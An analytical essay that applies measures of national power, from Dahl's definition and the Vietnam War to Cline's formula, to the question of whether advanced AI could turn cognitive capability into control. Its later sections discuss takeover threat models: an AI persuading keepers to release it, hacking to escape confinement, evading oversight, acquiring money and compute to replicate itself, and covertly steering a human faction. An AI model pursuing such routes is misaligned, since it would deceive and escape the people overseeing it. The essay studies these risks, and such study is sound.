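# Converting Capability into Power: Measures of National Power Applied to Advanced AI

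## Power as resources and power as results

In international relations, "power" can mean either what a state has (money, soldiers, factories, technology) or what it can make happen. People commonly assume that the first is a fair guide to the second. Scholars who doubt this often cite the American war in Vietnam.

In 1964 the United States wanted "an independent non-Communist South Vietnam", as the policy paper *Reassessment of U.S. Objectives in South Vietnam, 1964* put it. Officials were so committed to this goal that they dismissed withdrawal almost without discussion, according to Part IV C 2c of the *Pentagon Papers*, the Defense Department's secret history of the war. At its peak the American force numbered about half a million. American aircraft dropped about 7.7 million tons of bombs and other munitions on Indochina. *The Long Run Impact of Bombing Vietnam* (Miguel and Roland, 2006)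 puts the total at no less than three times what the United States dropped in the Second World War, or hundreds of kilograms for each inhabitant of prewar Vietnam. The war cost $738 billion in 2011 prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Costs of Major U.S. Wars* (2010), and the National Archives' *Vietnam War U.S. Military Fatal Casualty Statistics* list 58,220 American military dead. The United States gave up its military role with the Paris Peace Accords of 27 January 1973. Saigon fell to the North Vietnamese army and the Viet Cong on 29 and 30 April 1975 (Miller Center, *The Fall of Saigon*).

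The French record in the same country is odder still, because France did worse with more than ten times the troops. Mack (1975) points out in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* that France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of fifteen thousand, then lost it in 1954 with an expeditionary force of nearly two hundred thousand. The other side had changed, with the Vietnamese fighting a guerrilla war from 1946.

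### Dahl's definition

Much of the modern literature starts from a definition by the American political scientist Robert Dahl. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), he wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. The last clause matters most. If a man on a street corner commands drivers to keep to the right, they will all comply, but he has no power over them because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who diverts the same drivers from their usual route does have power over them.

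Dahl put this into numbers. Let p₁ be the probability that B does the thing if A acts, and p₂ the probability that B does it if A does not act. The amount of A's power is the difference:

M = p₁ − p₂

Suppose a student has a 0.01 probability of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 0.99 probability if the professor threatens to fail him. The professor's power over whether the student reads the book, M, is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If the threat makes no difference, M is zero. M is negative if an attempt at influence backfires, as when a father asks his son to stay and mow the lawn and the request makes the son go swimming instead. By Mack's account, the first French repression in Algeria backfired in this way, because it rallied the mass of the population to the rebels, who had not managed to do so themselves.

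The definition also requires that A's act come before B's response and that there be some connection between them. Dahl separated the base of power from its exercise. An American president's base includes patronage, the veto and popularity with voters. These are "inert, passive" until the president uses them, for example by promising a judgeship or threatening to veto a bill. Those acts are the means, the step between the base and the response.

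Dahl's definition of power is narrow. Barnett and Duvall (2005), in *Power in International Politics*, call it compulsory power and distinguish it from three other forms, which work through the rules of institutions, the social positions that actors hold relative to one another, and the shared ideas that make people the kind of actors they are. For example, a state that writes the rules of a trade body may never need to pressure anyone. It still makes sense to begin with Dahl's definition, because the claim that someone could take control of other people against their wishes is about power in his sense.

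### Two ways of measuring it

Anyone who wants to know how powerful a state is can count its resources or watch who prevails. (Some writers add a middle term: Tellis (2015), in *Assessing National Power in Asia*, distinguishes power as resources, as ability and as outcomes.)

Governments have to plan years ahead, and the great advantage of counting resources is that an analyst can do it before anything has happened. In the early 2000s a CIA unit, the Strategic Assessments Group, combined economic output, population, defence spending and a rougher measure of technological innovation into a single score. It gave the United States about 20 per cent of world power and China about 14, then projected the shares forward to 2015. *Measuring National Power* (2005), a RAND report by Treverton and Jones, describes this exercise and the view behind it, which treats states as "capability containers".

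Counting resources doesn't capture how skilfully a state will use them or how much it is willing to suffer, and a gross total also leaves out what the state must spend to keep itself going. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, calls the underlying mistake the vehicle fallacy, which is taking the thing that can produce power for power itself. Whisky can make someone drunk, but only if someone drinks it, and how drunk depends on the drinker and the company. The habit of counting continued during the fighting in Vietnam, where Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, measured progress by enemy body counts and kill ratios. By those measures, the Tet offensive of 1968, a wave of communist attacks across the South, was a heavy defeat for the attackers. Mack judges it the turning point of the war in their favour because of its effect on US politics. The president decided not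 to run again, and Washington refused the army's request for more men for the first time.

Watching who prevails avoids this problem because it measures what people care about. Dahl held that we can compare two actors' power from what they possess only to the extent that we can infer from it how others will respond. But we observe responses too late to use them for planning, and measuring power by them requires a guess about p₂, what B would have done anyway, which nobody observes. Different kinds of response also lack a common scale. Dahl could get ten students to an examination on a Friday afternoon, while the New Haven police could stop about half of the drivers who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. Dahl saw no valid way to say which of them had more power.

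A single result can also mislead. Kitchen argues that few people would call the United States less powerful than North Vietnam in the 1960s, and calls inferring power directly from outcomes a second fallacy, the exercise fallacy. Mack draws nearly the opposite lesson, that Vietnam showed the whole "capability" idea of power to be false. Their positions are closer than they sound. If power is a probability, one lost war is weak evidence about it, so Kitchen is right not to read too much into one. But Mack cites a series of cases, including Indonesia, Algeria, Cyprus and Aden, in which local movements got what they wanted from industrial states with far stronger armies, and a series is harder to attribute to luck. These cases do not show how often strong states lose, because Mack picked wars that they lost.

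### Scope and domain

Much of the confusion clears up once a claim about power specifies its domain, meaning the people or states over whom an actor has power, and its scope, meaning the matters on which the actor can move them. Baldwin, in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), insists that a statement about power that specifies neither conveys very little. One of his examples is the *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship that North Korea seized in 1968. Bombers loaded with nuclear weapons helped the United States to deter a nuclear attack on itself, but they were of little use for rescuing a ship at short notice. American resources were the same in both cases, but the domain had changed from the Soviet Union to North Korea, and the scope from preventing an attack to getting a ship back.

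The distinction between resources and results makes the American defeat in Vietnam seem less paradoxical. The United States could destroy almost anything it chose in North Vietnam, but it wanted a South Vietnamese state that would last. That depended on what the leaders in Hanoi would accept and what the people of the South would support.

### From resources to results

The conversion problem is the recurring gap between the resources an actor holds and the results it gets. Baldwin described two explanations for this gap. The actor may have used its resources badly, or the resources may have been suited to a different task.

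*Power analysis* (Guzzini, 2010) identifies a weakness in the first kind of explanation. After Vietnam, some scholars held that the United States had the strength to win but lacked the will to use it, a "conversion failure". An analyst can explain any defeat of the stronger side this way, so no outcome could count against the theory. A useful explanation based on conversion has to specify which step fails and under what conditions, preferably before the event.

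That calls for a list of steps. The RAND report has three levels: resources, the national processes that convert them into something usable, and outcomes. It helps to split the middle level in two, and to give the other side's response a place of its own:

**resources → mobilisation → usable instruments → influence on others → results**

Mobilisation is getting hold of resources and committing them to a purpose. Organisation and training turn those resources into a usable instrument, as when steel, recruits and money become a division that can fight. Influence is the change in what others do (Dahl's M). Results are the state of affairs the actor wanted, which may not come about even when others give way, because accidents and third parties also affect it.

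In Vietnam, the first visible loss between American resources and results came at mobilisation. According to the Congressional Research Service, the war took 2.3 per cent of American economic output in 1968, its costliest year, compared with 35.8 per cent for the Second World War in 1945. The troops in Vietnam made up about a quarter of one per cent of the American population. Mack's explanation is that the war was total for the Vietnamese communists but limited for the United States. Because the communists could not invade the United States, no American government could ask its public for the sacrifices of 1945, and opposition at home grew with the war's burden. This explanation relies on will, but it largely avoids Guzzini's objection because anyone can check beforehand whether the weaker side threatens the stronger side's survival.

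The United States committed enormous resources to the war, but they produced a great deal of destruction and too little influence, so incomplete mobilisation only partly explains the outcome. North Vietnam's leaders thought time was on their side and refused to negotiate seriously, according to the State Department's history, *Ending the Vietnam War, 1973-1975*. Nobody knows whether full mobilisation would have changed their minds. It might have devastated the North and still left a government in Saigon that could not stand alone.

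### Why the chain matters for AI

Arguments that a superhuman AI could take control begin with a resource, cognition far beyond any human's, and end with a result, control. In the best-known version, the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humanity would depend in the same way on a superintelligent machine. The comparison covers the resource and the result but not the steps between them. In the human case, those steps included many thousands of years of accumulating tools, numbers and institutions, and the argument needs some account of what would take the place of that accumulation for an AI.

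Cognition is more than another resource like coal, because skill in using resources is itself largely cognitive, and resource counts miss skill. A very capable AI might therefore improve every later link in the chain from resources to results, as well as the first. The Vietnam case leaves open how much that would help. If Mack is right, the United States did not lose because it lacked cleverness, and a better strategist could have helped most by advising against the war.

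Bostrom calls the end point a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other things large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) reading guide to his chapter on the subject, drew a long discussion of what would meet that standard. In Dahl's terms, such an advantage is power whose domain is everyone and whose scope is nearly everything, so saying that an AI could gain it is a far larger claim than saying that it could win a war or a market. The standard also depends on the period. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now, and that domination may require much more than the ability to destroy. Because an advantage is decisive only if it is sufficient for domination, the definition includes successful conversion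 of the lead into power, and nobody can tell that a lead is decisive by looking at the lead alone.

The holder might be a state or it might be the AI, and the chain looks different in each case.

A state that holds powerful AI already has other means of turning resources into results: taxes, an army, laws that its citizens mostly obey, and allies. AI adds to its resources and perhaps to its skill. The state still faces the old obstacles, including a public that may refuse to pay for a distant war and opponents who may care more about the outcome. The United States may have been able to dominate the world during the few years when only it had atomic bombs. Commenters under the reading guide disagreed about this, and Grace remarked there that even if the country could have done it, any small group involved would have found it hard.

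An AI system acting for itself starts with little besides cognition. It has no territory, taxpayers or troops, and someone else owns the computers it runs on. A government can mobilise resources largely by law, but for such a system mobilisation would already be an exercise of power over people, because it would have to persuade, pay, deceive or coerce them, or break into machines they control. Wealth alone might not carry it far. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that an economically dominant firm would be more likely to have its assets seized by force than to start seizing other people's, though he agreed that a very fast jump in capability, especially an unexpected one, could still produce a decisive advantage. But an AI acting for itself has no electorate to grow tired of the conflict, the constraint that decided the Vietnam War on Mack's account.

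The two cases could be hard to tell apart from outside. Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant, suggested that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them on strategy. Until the war ended, that faction's generals could well believe that the AI was their tool.

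## Inventories of national power and their multipliers

Estimating what advanced AI would add to someone's power requires a list of power's components. Höhn (2011), in *Geopolitics and the Measurement of National Power*, catalogues 69 formulas that combine anywhere from two to 236 variables into one score. Some formulas count skill and resolve as further items on the list, alongside coal and soldiers, while others treat them as a multiplier that scales everything else. The case that superior cognition could lead to control changes considerably depending on which approach is right.

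### Morgenthau's nine elements

The classic inventory of national power comes from Hans Morgenthau's textbook *Politics Among Nations* (1948). Morgenthau was a founder of modern realism, the school that sees world politics as a struggle for power. *National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021) lists his nine elements as geography, natural resources, industrial capacity, military preparedness, population, national character, national morale, the quality of diplomacy and the quality of government.

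Geography, natural resources, industrial capacity and population are material, and an analyst can look most of them up. National character, morale, diplomacy and government are qualitative. Military preparedness combines both kinds, since it includes technology and troop numbers as well as leadership and the quality of the troops.

The line between material and qualitative elements is less clear than the list suggests, because what counts as a resource depends on what people know how to do with it. Jablonsky (1997), in *National Power*, notes that the iron ore of the Mesabi range had no value to the tribes who lived near Lake Superior, and that Arabian oil once had none to the nomads who lived above it. Morgenthau also warned against judging a state by any one element. Jablonsky's examples are Brazil's size, Pakistan's population, Belgium's industry and Switzerland's army, none of which made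 its country a first-rank power.

Morgenthau thought diplomacy should direct the other elements of national power. War on the Rocks' *Morgenthau, On Diplomacy* lists the four tasks he assigned to it: fit a state's objectives to its actual and potential power, assess other states' objectives and their actual and potential power, judge how far the two sets of objectives are compatible, and choose suitable means. All four concern using the other elements well, and a state that fails at them can waste any amount of industrial and military strength, roughly as the United States did in Vietnam.

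Skill in organising resources can partly make up for having fewer of them. Daniels and Chang repeat an example from the Pentagon strategist Andrew Marshall. In 1938 Japan had about half the population of the United States and a tenth of its output. It still built a navy that could challenge the American one, though it lost the war.

### Cline's formula

Morgenthau listed his elements without adding them up. Ray Cline, who had been the CIA's deputy director for intelligence and then head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, published a formula in 1975 that combined a similar set:

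Pp = (C + E + M) × (S + W)

Pp is perceived power, C is critical mass (population and territory), E is economic capability, and M is military capability. S is strategic purpose, or how well a government sets its goals, and W is national will, or how far its citizens will support those goals.

Höhn reports the scales Cline used in 1975. A state could earn up to 10 points for critical mass, split evenly between population and territory, and up to 20 for its economy, with 10 for output and 2 each for energy, minerals, industry, food grains and trade. Military capability was worth up to another 20, including 15 for nuclear forces. The material total, at most 50, was multiplied by the sum of purpose and will, each of which could reach 1.0, so the maximum score was 100. In 1977 Cline enlarged the material scale about tenfold but did not change the multiplier.

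Suppose state A has the full 50 material points and a multiplier of 0.7, while state B has 45 points and a multiplier of 1.5. A has more resources, but its perceived power is 50 × 0.7 = 35, while B's is 45 × 1.5 = 67.5, nearly twice as much. In general, B overtakes A when the ratio of B's multiplier to A's exceeds the ratio of A's resources to B's. Here that threshold is 50/45, so B would have overtaken A with a multiplier for purpose and will just over 11 per cent higher than A's.

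The totals in this example, 35 for the United States and 67.5 for the Soviet Union, are the ones Cline published in 1975. The inputs are illustrative, but the difference in multipliers must account for most of the gap. Material scores stop at 50, so a total of 67.5 requires a multiplier of at least 1.35. With the same multiplier, the United States would have had at most 26 material points, which is hard to believe of the world's largest economy and one of its two great nuclear powers.

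| Index year | Maximum score | Soviet Union (Russia in 1992) | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 100 | 67.5 | 35 | 1.9 |
| 1977 | 1,030 | 523 | 421 | 1.2 |
| 1980 | 1,060 | 458 | 304 | 1.5 |
| 1992 | 1,040 | 328 | 550 | 0.6 |

On Cline's measure, the Soviet Union had about twice the American score in 1975, but only about a quarter more in 1977. The two countries' land and factories did not change enough in two years to explain the difference. Part of it may come from Cline's new weights, which reduced nuclear forces from 30 per cent of the material total to 19 per cent.

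Höhn attributes the United States' low score to Cline's view of Vietnam as a humiliating defeat, brought on by misguided strategy and lack of resolve. On this reading, Cline's scoring served his policy recommendations. Robert Thompson, a British counterinsurgency expert, had proposed a nearly identical formula in 1974, in which manpower and applied resources were multiplied by will. Former president Richard Nixon endorsed it in 1980 and argued that the United States had to recover its willpower to compete with Moscow.

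*Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age* (Tellis, Bially and colleagues, 2000) warns that aggregate indicators can mislead. It cites the Soviet Union and Iraq, which both rated as significant powers before the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 and Iraq failed in war. An essay in the foreign-policy magazine The American Interest goes further and accuses scholars of exaggerating Soviet power for more than forty years.

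This outcome counts against Cline's scores more than against his idea of a multiplier. The Soviet Union fell apart with its army and nuclear warheads largely intact. Much of what failed was the government's ability to set a strategy and the people's willingness to follow it, which S and W represent. A measure of resources alone would also have missed this. A multiplier could in principle have captured it, but Cline set the Soviet Union's too high.

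Cline defended his formula as a measure of perceived power, arguing that governments act on how strong other states look, and he openly described the scores as his own judgements. But in that case, governments should have been surveyed. Saaty and Khouja, whose 1976 index Höhn also describes, surveyed "experienced people" about the importance of wealth, trade, technology, military strength and human resources in comparisons between seven countries. Their index, which had no term for will, put American influence in 1973 at two and a half times the Soviet level.

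### Comprehensive national power

Chinese researchers in particular built on Cline's work. From the late 1980s they published a series of indices of "comprehensive national power", meaning all of a state's strength, not just its armed forces. Chinese designers account for 16 per cent of the formulas in Höhn's catalogue, second only to Americans. Some adapted Cline's equation directly, including Zhu Xian and Xiao Lazhen, who published an extended version in 1999.

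Höhn quotes the scholar Yan Xuetong, who wrote in 2006 that national power is the product of hard and soft power, not their sum, and that soft power matters just as much as hard power. In a product, the two matter equally in the sense that a 10 per cent increase in either raises the total by 10 per cent. Giving soft power a larger weight doesn't change the ranking, because doubling the weight doubles every country's score. To make soft power count for more, an analyst must raise it to an exponent above one or spread the soft-power scores more widely.

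The spread of the multipliers determines how large a material disadvantage a state can overcome. If they run from 0.7 to 1.5, as in the example above, the best-led state can overcome a disadvantage of at most about two to one. That is enough to reorder the great powers, but not to lift Cuba above the United States.

The Chinese enthusiasm is somewhat odd, because Cline was a committed anticommunist who had been the CIA's station chief in Taiwan. Critics say he used the soft factors to favour anticommunist allies. Taiwan scores higher than India in the 1992 index, at 195 to 147.

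### Sums and products

Extreme cases show what each form of equation assumes. In a product, if either bracket is zero, the total is zero. This implies that skill with nothing to work on achieves nothing and that an arsenal nobody is willing to use is worthless, which both seem about right.

A sum gives stranger results at the extremes. The essay in The American Interest proposes an index that gives 15 per cent to social capital (the health, education and mutual trust of citizens), 20 to governance, 40 to military strength and 25 to the economy. A perfectly governed and contented country with no army and no economy would get 35 points out of 100. The essay cites Bhutan, where happiness brings little power, to justify a low weight for the soft categories, but a low weight reduces the error without removing it.

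The sum is more plausible than the product when skill becomes very large. Designers of additive indices nearly always cap each item or express it as a share of the world total, so no single item can swamp the rest. In an index that Cox and Jacobson published in 1973, prestige could contribute at most 3 points out of 27, and they admitted that this was probably too little. In a product with no cap, a large enough multiplier outweighs any finite lead in resources. People who argue that a superintelligence could overpower everyone else tend to assume an uncapped product, often without saying so. Cline's ceiling of 2 on the multiplier rules this out, but the ceiling was a choice of scale, and he had not measured how much skill can multiply resources.

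In some products, no single factor dominates so easily. The usual index of material capability, CINC, averages a state's world shares of six things, such as steel output and military personnel. Kadera and Sorokin proposed in 2004 to multiply the six shares and take the sixth root instead. Doubling one share then raises the index by only 12 per cent, and one share must grow 64-fold to double the index by itself. Höhn notes that this change reduces how much China's huge population raises its score in the 1950s. If cognition works like one factor of six, with the other five held fixed, even an enormous lead in it would produce only a modest lead in power.

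All of these equations measure power at a single moment, a limitation that matters most for an AI acting on its own behalf. Such an AI starts with hardly any material resources, so an equation that multiplies by resources gives it a score close to zero. But skill also helps an actor acquire resources. An actor that starts with one unit and increases it by 50 per cent a year will, in the tenth year, pass a rival that stays at 50 units. This growth requires some resources to begin with, since a percentage increase on zero is still zero. An AI's initial score therefore matters less than whether it can acquire its first resources and whether the people who own the rest let it keep growing.

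A single multiplier is also appropriate only if skill improves every resource equally, which Daniels and Chang give reasons to doubt. An army that excels at high-intensity war may be poor at fighting insurgents, and major inventions change the "coefficients" of particular elements separately. Light cavalry, ocean-going navies and ballistic missiles, for example, each reduced the protection that distance gave. Inventions also add new elements of power. The railway made access to steel one, and Daniels and Chang expected the ability to use large amounts of computing power to become another. By this account, AI would alter many terms of the equation by different amounts, and some of a state's existing assets could lose value.

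### Who scores the multiplier?

Critics usually object that nobody else can reproduce Cline's formula, because S and W rest on his opinion, with no data behind them. Later analysis found a correlation of −0.17 between the material and soft scores in the 1975 index, which means that they were almost unrelated. One would expect this result if will really is a separate ingredient of power, but also if the scores were arbitrary.

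Timing makes the problem worse. In 1977 Cline gave Iran 128 points, more than China, France or Britain. In 1980, after the revolution that overthrew the shah, he gave it 16. Scores generally fell between those editions, but by much less than a factor of eight, and Iran still had its territory, its people and its oil. The lower score reasonably describes a state in upheaval, but it came too late to serve as a forecast for anyone who had relied on the 1977 figure. Guzzini's objection to "conversion failure" applies equally to a multiplier that an analyst sets after seeing the result.

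In 1972, Steven Rosen tried to measure will more objectively. In his formula, which Höhn reproduces, the balance between two sides is the ratio of their resources multiplied by the ratio of their tolerance for costs. One of his measures of tolerance was war dead as a share of population. North Vietnam and the Viet Cong had lost about 800,000 people out of some 20 million, or 4 per cent. The United States had lost fewer than 50,000 out of more than 200 million, or about 0.025 per cent. Taken literally, this ratio of 160 to one means the Vietnamese communists could match an enemy with 160 times their resources. Deaths can be counted, which makes them a better measure than opinion. But they become known only as a war goes on, and they show only what each side has suffered so far, which may be much less than it would tolerate.

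Some designers respond by leaving will and leadership out, but an index without a multiplier in effect gives every state a multiplier of one. CINC's designers considered separate indicators for social organisation, national unity and technical skill, but judged that their six material measures already reflected them. In 2004, the Taiwanese scholar Chang Chin-Lung removed Cline's subjective terms, tried three purely statistical versions, and then picked the one whose results he found most convincing.

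Leaving out will and skill can also produce plainly wrong answers. Rosecrance and colleagues ranked the European powers from 1870 to 1881 on 25 objective variables, including railway mileage and university enrolment, and deliberately avoided subjective assessment. France ranked above Germany every year until 1880, even though Germany had decisively defeated it in the war of 1870–71. The diplomatic historian Paul Schroeder compared the method to a drunk looking for a lost coin under the street lamp because the light is better there.

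Schroeder suggested finding out how knowledgeable people at the time weighed the elements of power. This at least fixes the multiplier before the outcome is known, and it would also work for present-day estimates if the assessors write them down in advance. The estimates can still be poor. Jablonsky recalls that in the late 1930s many observers thought France was more than a match for Nazi Germany.

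## Lists of cognitive capabilities compared with the inventories

Inventories of national power usually have only one or two entries for skill, such as Cline's "strategic purpose". Writers on advanced AI divide skill into many parts and say much less about coal, soldiers or territory.

### Bostrom's six skills

The best-known list is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He wanted to describe what a very capable AI could do, and doubted that any score would help. If someone established that a machine had an IQ of 6,455, nobody would know what it could accomplish. It might have less general intelligence than an ordinary adult and simply be very good at test questions. Bostrom therefore listed six tasks that matter strategically, with what success at each would yield:

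- Intelligence amplification, or skill at improving AI, lets a system make itself more capable.
- Strategizing lets it reach distant goals and overcome intelligent opponents.
- Social manipulation wins it human helpers, persuades its keepers to release it, and steers states and organisations.
- Hacking brings stolen money and computing power, escape from confinement, and control of infrastructure or military robots.
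- Technology research produces weapons, surveillance systems and the means to settle space.
- Economic productivity earns money, which buys influence, services and hardware.

Bostrom says a system has a superpower if it sufficiently excels at one of these tasks. In strategizing, manipulation and hacking, it must be far better than its human opponents, such as security experts. In the other three tasks, its ability must substantially exceed that of the rest of civilisation combined. An AI doing chemistry, for example, would have to outdo all the world's laboratories together, not only the best living chemist.

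Some of these skills can produce the others. *Superintelligence 8*, the next instalment of Grace's reading guide, notes that a system good at AI research might build the social skills it lacks. Few of Morgenthau's elements can produce others in this way, since having iron ore, for example, does not improve a country's diplomats.

### What Google tests for

AI companies keep shorter lists to decide which abilities to test. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers five: helping people to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; helping with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; and "stealth and situational awareness". The last is the ability to get around basic oversight and to discover and use details of the setting where the model runs. Google sets its main thresholds by identifying the foreseeable paths to severe harm and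 the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them.

Four of the five entries overlap with Bostrom's list, although weapons are only a small part of technology research. Strategizing and economic productivity have no separate entries, but Google also assesses general abilities such as reasoning and agency. The omission makes sense because the list starts from severe harm, and an AI that earned a fortune legally or gave a government excellent advice would add to someone's power without triggering an alert.

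Other lists include different capabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, counts political strategy among dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves persuasion to the company's other policies, while Google tests for manipulation. The lists also change quickly. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI is revising its framework again.

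### The lists side by side

The table below matches each skill with the element of national power it most resembles, using Morgenthau's inventory where possible. The last column lists what each skill would need in order to have much effect. These requirements are inferences from how each skill works, and neither Bostrom nor Google sets them out in this form.

| Cognitive skill | Nearest item on Google's list | National element it resembles | Material or social complement |
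|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Machine-learning research | No close match; perhaps quality of government, which can improve the other elements | Chips, electricity, data, time for experiments |
| Strategizing | None | Quality of diplomacy | Forces, money or allies to direct; information about rivals |
| Social manipulation | Harmful manipulation | Quality of diplomacy; national morale | An audience, some trust, and listeners who are in a position to act |
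| Hacking | Cyberattack | Military preparedness | Access to networks; targets that depend on them |
| Technology research | Weapons, in part | Industrial capacity; military technology | Laboratories, materials, factories |
| Economic productivity | None | Industrial capacity | Capital, customers, enforceable ownership |
| Stealth and situational awareness (Google only) | The same | No close match; secrecy in war and diplomacy | Overseers with limited means of checking |

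Bostrom's strategizing and Morgenthau's diplomacy are the closest pair. Morgenthau's four tasks for diplomacy, which range from fitting aims to resources to choosing suitable means, would describe Bostrom's skill as well. Strategizing and diplomacy are also both of little use to an actor with nothing to direct.

Research and industrial capacity match less well. Research yields a design, but a state that wants a thousand aircraft also needs factories. Bostrom recognises part of this problem when he suggests that an engineering AI might need abilities outside engineering, including knowing how to procure materials. He treats procurement as a further skill, whereas Morgenthau would have counted the materials as a further resource. Both accounts are incomplete, because obtaining materials requires a competent buyer as well as money and a willing seller.

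Economic productivity depends on other people's cooperation in a less obvious way, because wealth in a brokerage account is a claim that others have to honour. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one participant imagined an AI making trillions of dollars by trading shares. Another replied that, rather than tolerate such dominance, the world would close its electronic markets and make buyers sign for their shares in person. That may be too confident, since closing the markets would be very costly and governments might notice late.

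Organisations can also refuse good ideas. Daniels and Chang recall that the US Air Force preferred crewed bombers to intercontinental missiles, which were more likely to survive an attack, until President Eisenhower pressured it directly. Many European armies failed to copy Napoleon's mass armies, even after his victories, because mass recruitment threatened their own hierarchies. In both cases the better method was known, but no one had the authority or the wish to impose it.

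### Stocks and abilities

Inventories of national power consist mostly of things an analyst can count on a given date, such as oil reserves, warships or people, while the cognitive lists consist of abilities. The inventories do include some abilities, such as diplomacy and good government, but analysts have found these the hardest entries to score.

An owner can spend a stock or lose it to a thief, whereas using an ability does not use it up. AI has features of both. The ability is in software that can be copied, but each running copy occupies computers. If one copy needs eight chips, a company with 80,000 chips can run 10,000 copies at once, while a thief with the same software and 80 chips can run ten. A test of a single copy would give both the same score, yet the company can do a thousand times as much work. Computing power therefore belongs in an inventory, and Daniels and Chang would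 add data, AI specialists and organisations adapted to AI.

Some capability lists include the ability to acquire the kinds of resources that the inventories count. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts earning or seizing money and computing resources among the abilities that could undermine human control. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, quotes a similar entry from the May 2024 version of Google's safety framework, a threshold for a model that could acquire resources on its own and use them to run more copies of itself. Version 3.1 of the framework has no such threshold.

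One set of tests suggests that acquiring a resource is also easier than keeping it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for five leading models in the third quarter of 2025 on a benchmark of the skills a model would need to replicate itself. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and maintain access to them. The scores are more than a year old and models have improved since, so the results are better evidence of which steps are harder than of what AI can do now.

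### What no skill supplies at once

Territory, population, legitimacy and allies appear in accounts of national power but have no counterpart on Bostrom's list or Google's. A skilled actor can gain all of them, but this takes time and usually depends on others who can refuse.

AI could substitute for population more easily than for any other element of national power. Copies of a model can do the work of clerks, programmers and analysts, and a country can add them without waiting twenty years for children to grow up. Robots might eventually do the work of soldiers and factory hands, though they would have to be built first. The copies would supply labour, but people also pay taxes, vote, and give a government its claim to rule.

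Legitimacy, the belief that a ruler has the right to command, makes nearly everything else a state does easier, because people who accept its authority need little watching. Persuasion might create some legitimacy. But people also judge rulers by their record and by whether they gained office under accepted rules, and an actor that took power by deception would have reason to fear discovery. Allies pose a similar problem, because they keep control of the bases, troops and markets they contribute and can withdraw them.

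These gaps matter most for an AI acting on its own. It would have to fill them using only the skills in the table, and the people it needed would be free to object.

### The choice of yardstick

Inventories measure power relative to rivals. CINC, for instance, uses shares of a world total, so a country that doubles its steel output keeps the same share if every other country doubles its own. Capability lists usually compare an AI with people. The AI Security Institute grades its hacking tasks in four steps, from technical non-expert to expert. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an AI is rated "High" for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer (*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*).

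Google compares AI with more than a single human. A model reaches Google's highest threshold for machine-learning research if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at about the same cost. For misuse, Google compares the expected harm with what would happen without generative AI. This partly takes opponents into account, because the harm depends on how well the targets defend themselves. Google also cites automated cyber-defence as a reason not to recommend more expensive security for models that are good at hacking.

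An AI can outperform every human expert and still give its owner no advantage over a rival with an equally good one. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) defines advanced capability as outperforming the best humans at tasks, such as research and persuasion, that "grant significant power in today's world". The qualifier "today's world" matters because a skill often grants power partly by being rare, as literacy did for scribes when few other people could read.

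Bostrom avoids this problem by defining superpowers relative to rivals or to the rest of civilisation, but his standard is very hard to test. A laboratory can compare an AI with a few dozen experts, but not with the combined research of the whole world.

### Two readings of the lists

On one reading, the cognitive lists repeat the old mistake of measuring power by counting resources, except that they count skills instead of steel. *Superintelligence 8* quotes an objection of this kind from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom attributes human dominance to a slight expansion of the mental faculties that other animals have. Davis replies that brains grew much more before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. A superintelligence might be cleverer than humans without controlling them, as an elephant is cleverer than a mouse but doesn't control it. Power therefore need not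 rise in step with intelligence, but it could still rise sharply past a threshold. Bostrom has one in mind, the point at which human faculties became good enough to pass knowledge on and let it accumulate. An AI trained on human writing begins with much of that knowledge, but without the tools and institutions that accumulated alongside it.

Some AI risk assessments already treat capability as only one of the things a system needs to cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives three conditions for a severe loss of human control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and an environment that provides the opportunity. The environment includes how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it is permitted to do. A model that can rent cloud computers has opportunities that the same model lacks as a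 customer-service chatbot. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* attaches a similar condition to Astra, the first model the company placed at its "Critical" level for hacking. Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, given "the right tools and access".

These lists can also be read as lists of conversion skills, which the inventories leave vague. Cline, for example, reduced nearly all of these skills to a number between zero and one. Bostrom's six capabilities fit the chain from resources to results quite well. Hacking, economic productivity and social manipulation mobilise resources, technology research turns them into usable instruments, and strategizing and social manipulation use those instruments to gain influence.

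People who believe in a decisive AI lead explain how capability would become power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls their view the dominance doctrine. It holds that whoever first automates AI research will pull steadily further ahead, then use the lead to develop new weapons, disable rivals' means of retaliation and expand production by automating key industries. This account rests on forecasts, however, and Amadori and colleagues add that the winning state might not remain stable at home.

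The second reading is right about what kind of thing the lists contain. Whether we can learn anything about conversion from them depends on how their compilers define each skill. Bengio and colleagues define agentic capabilities partly as achieving goals "in spite of obstacles", and persuasion as the ability to convince others to act or believe. Because these definitions include the result, anything that has those abilities in full already has considerable power in Dahl's sense. It also follows that nobody can be sure an AI has them until it has prevailed against real opposition.

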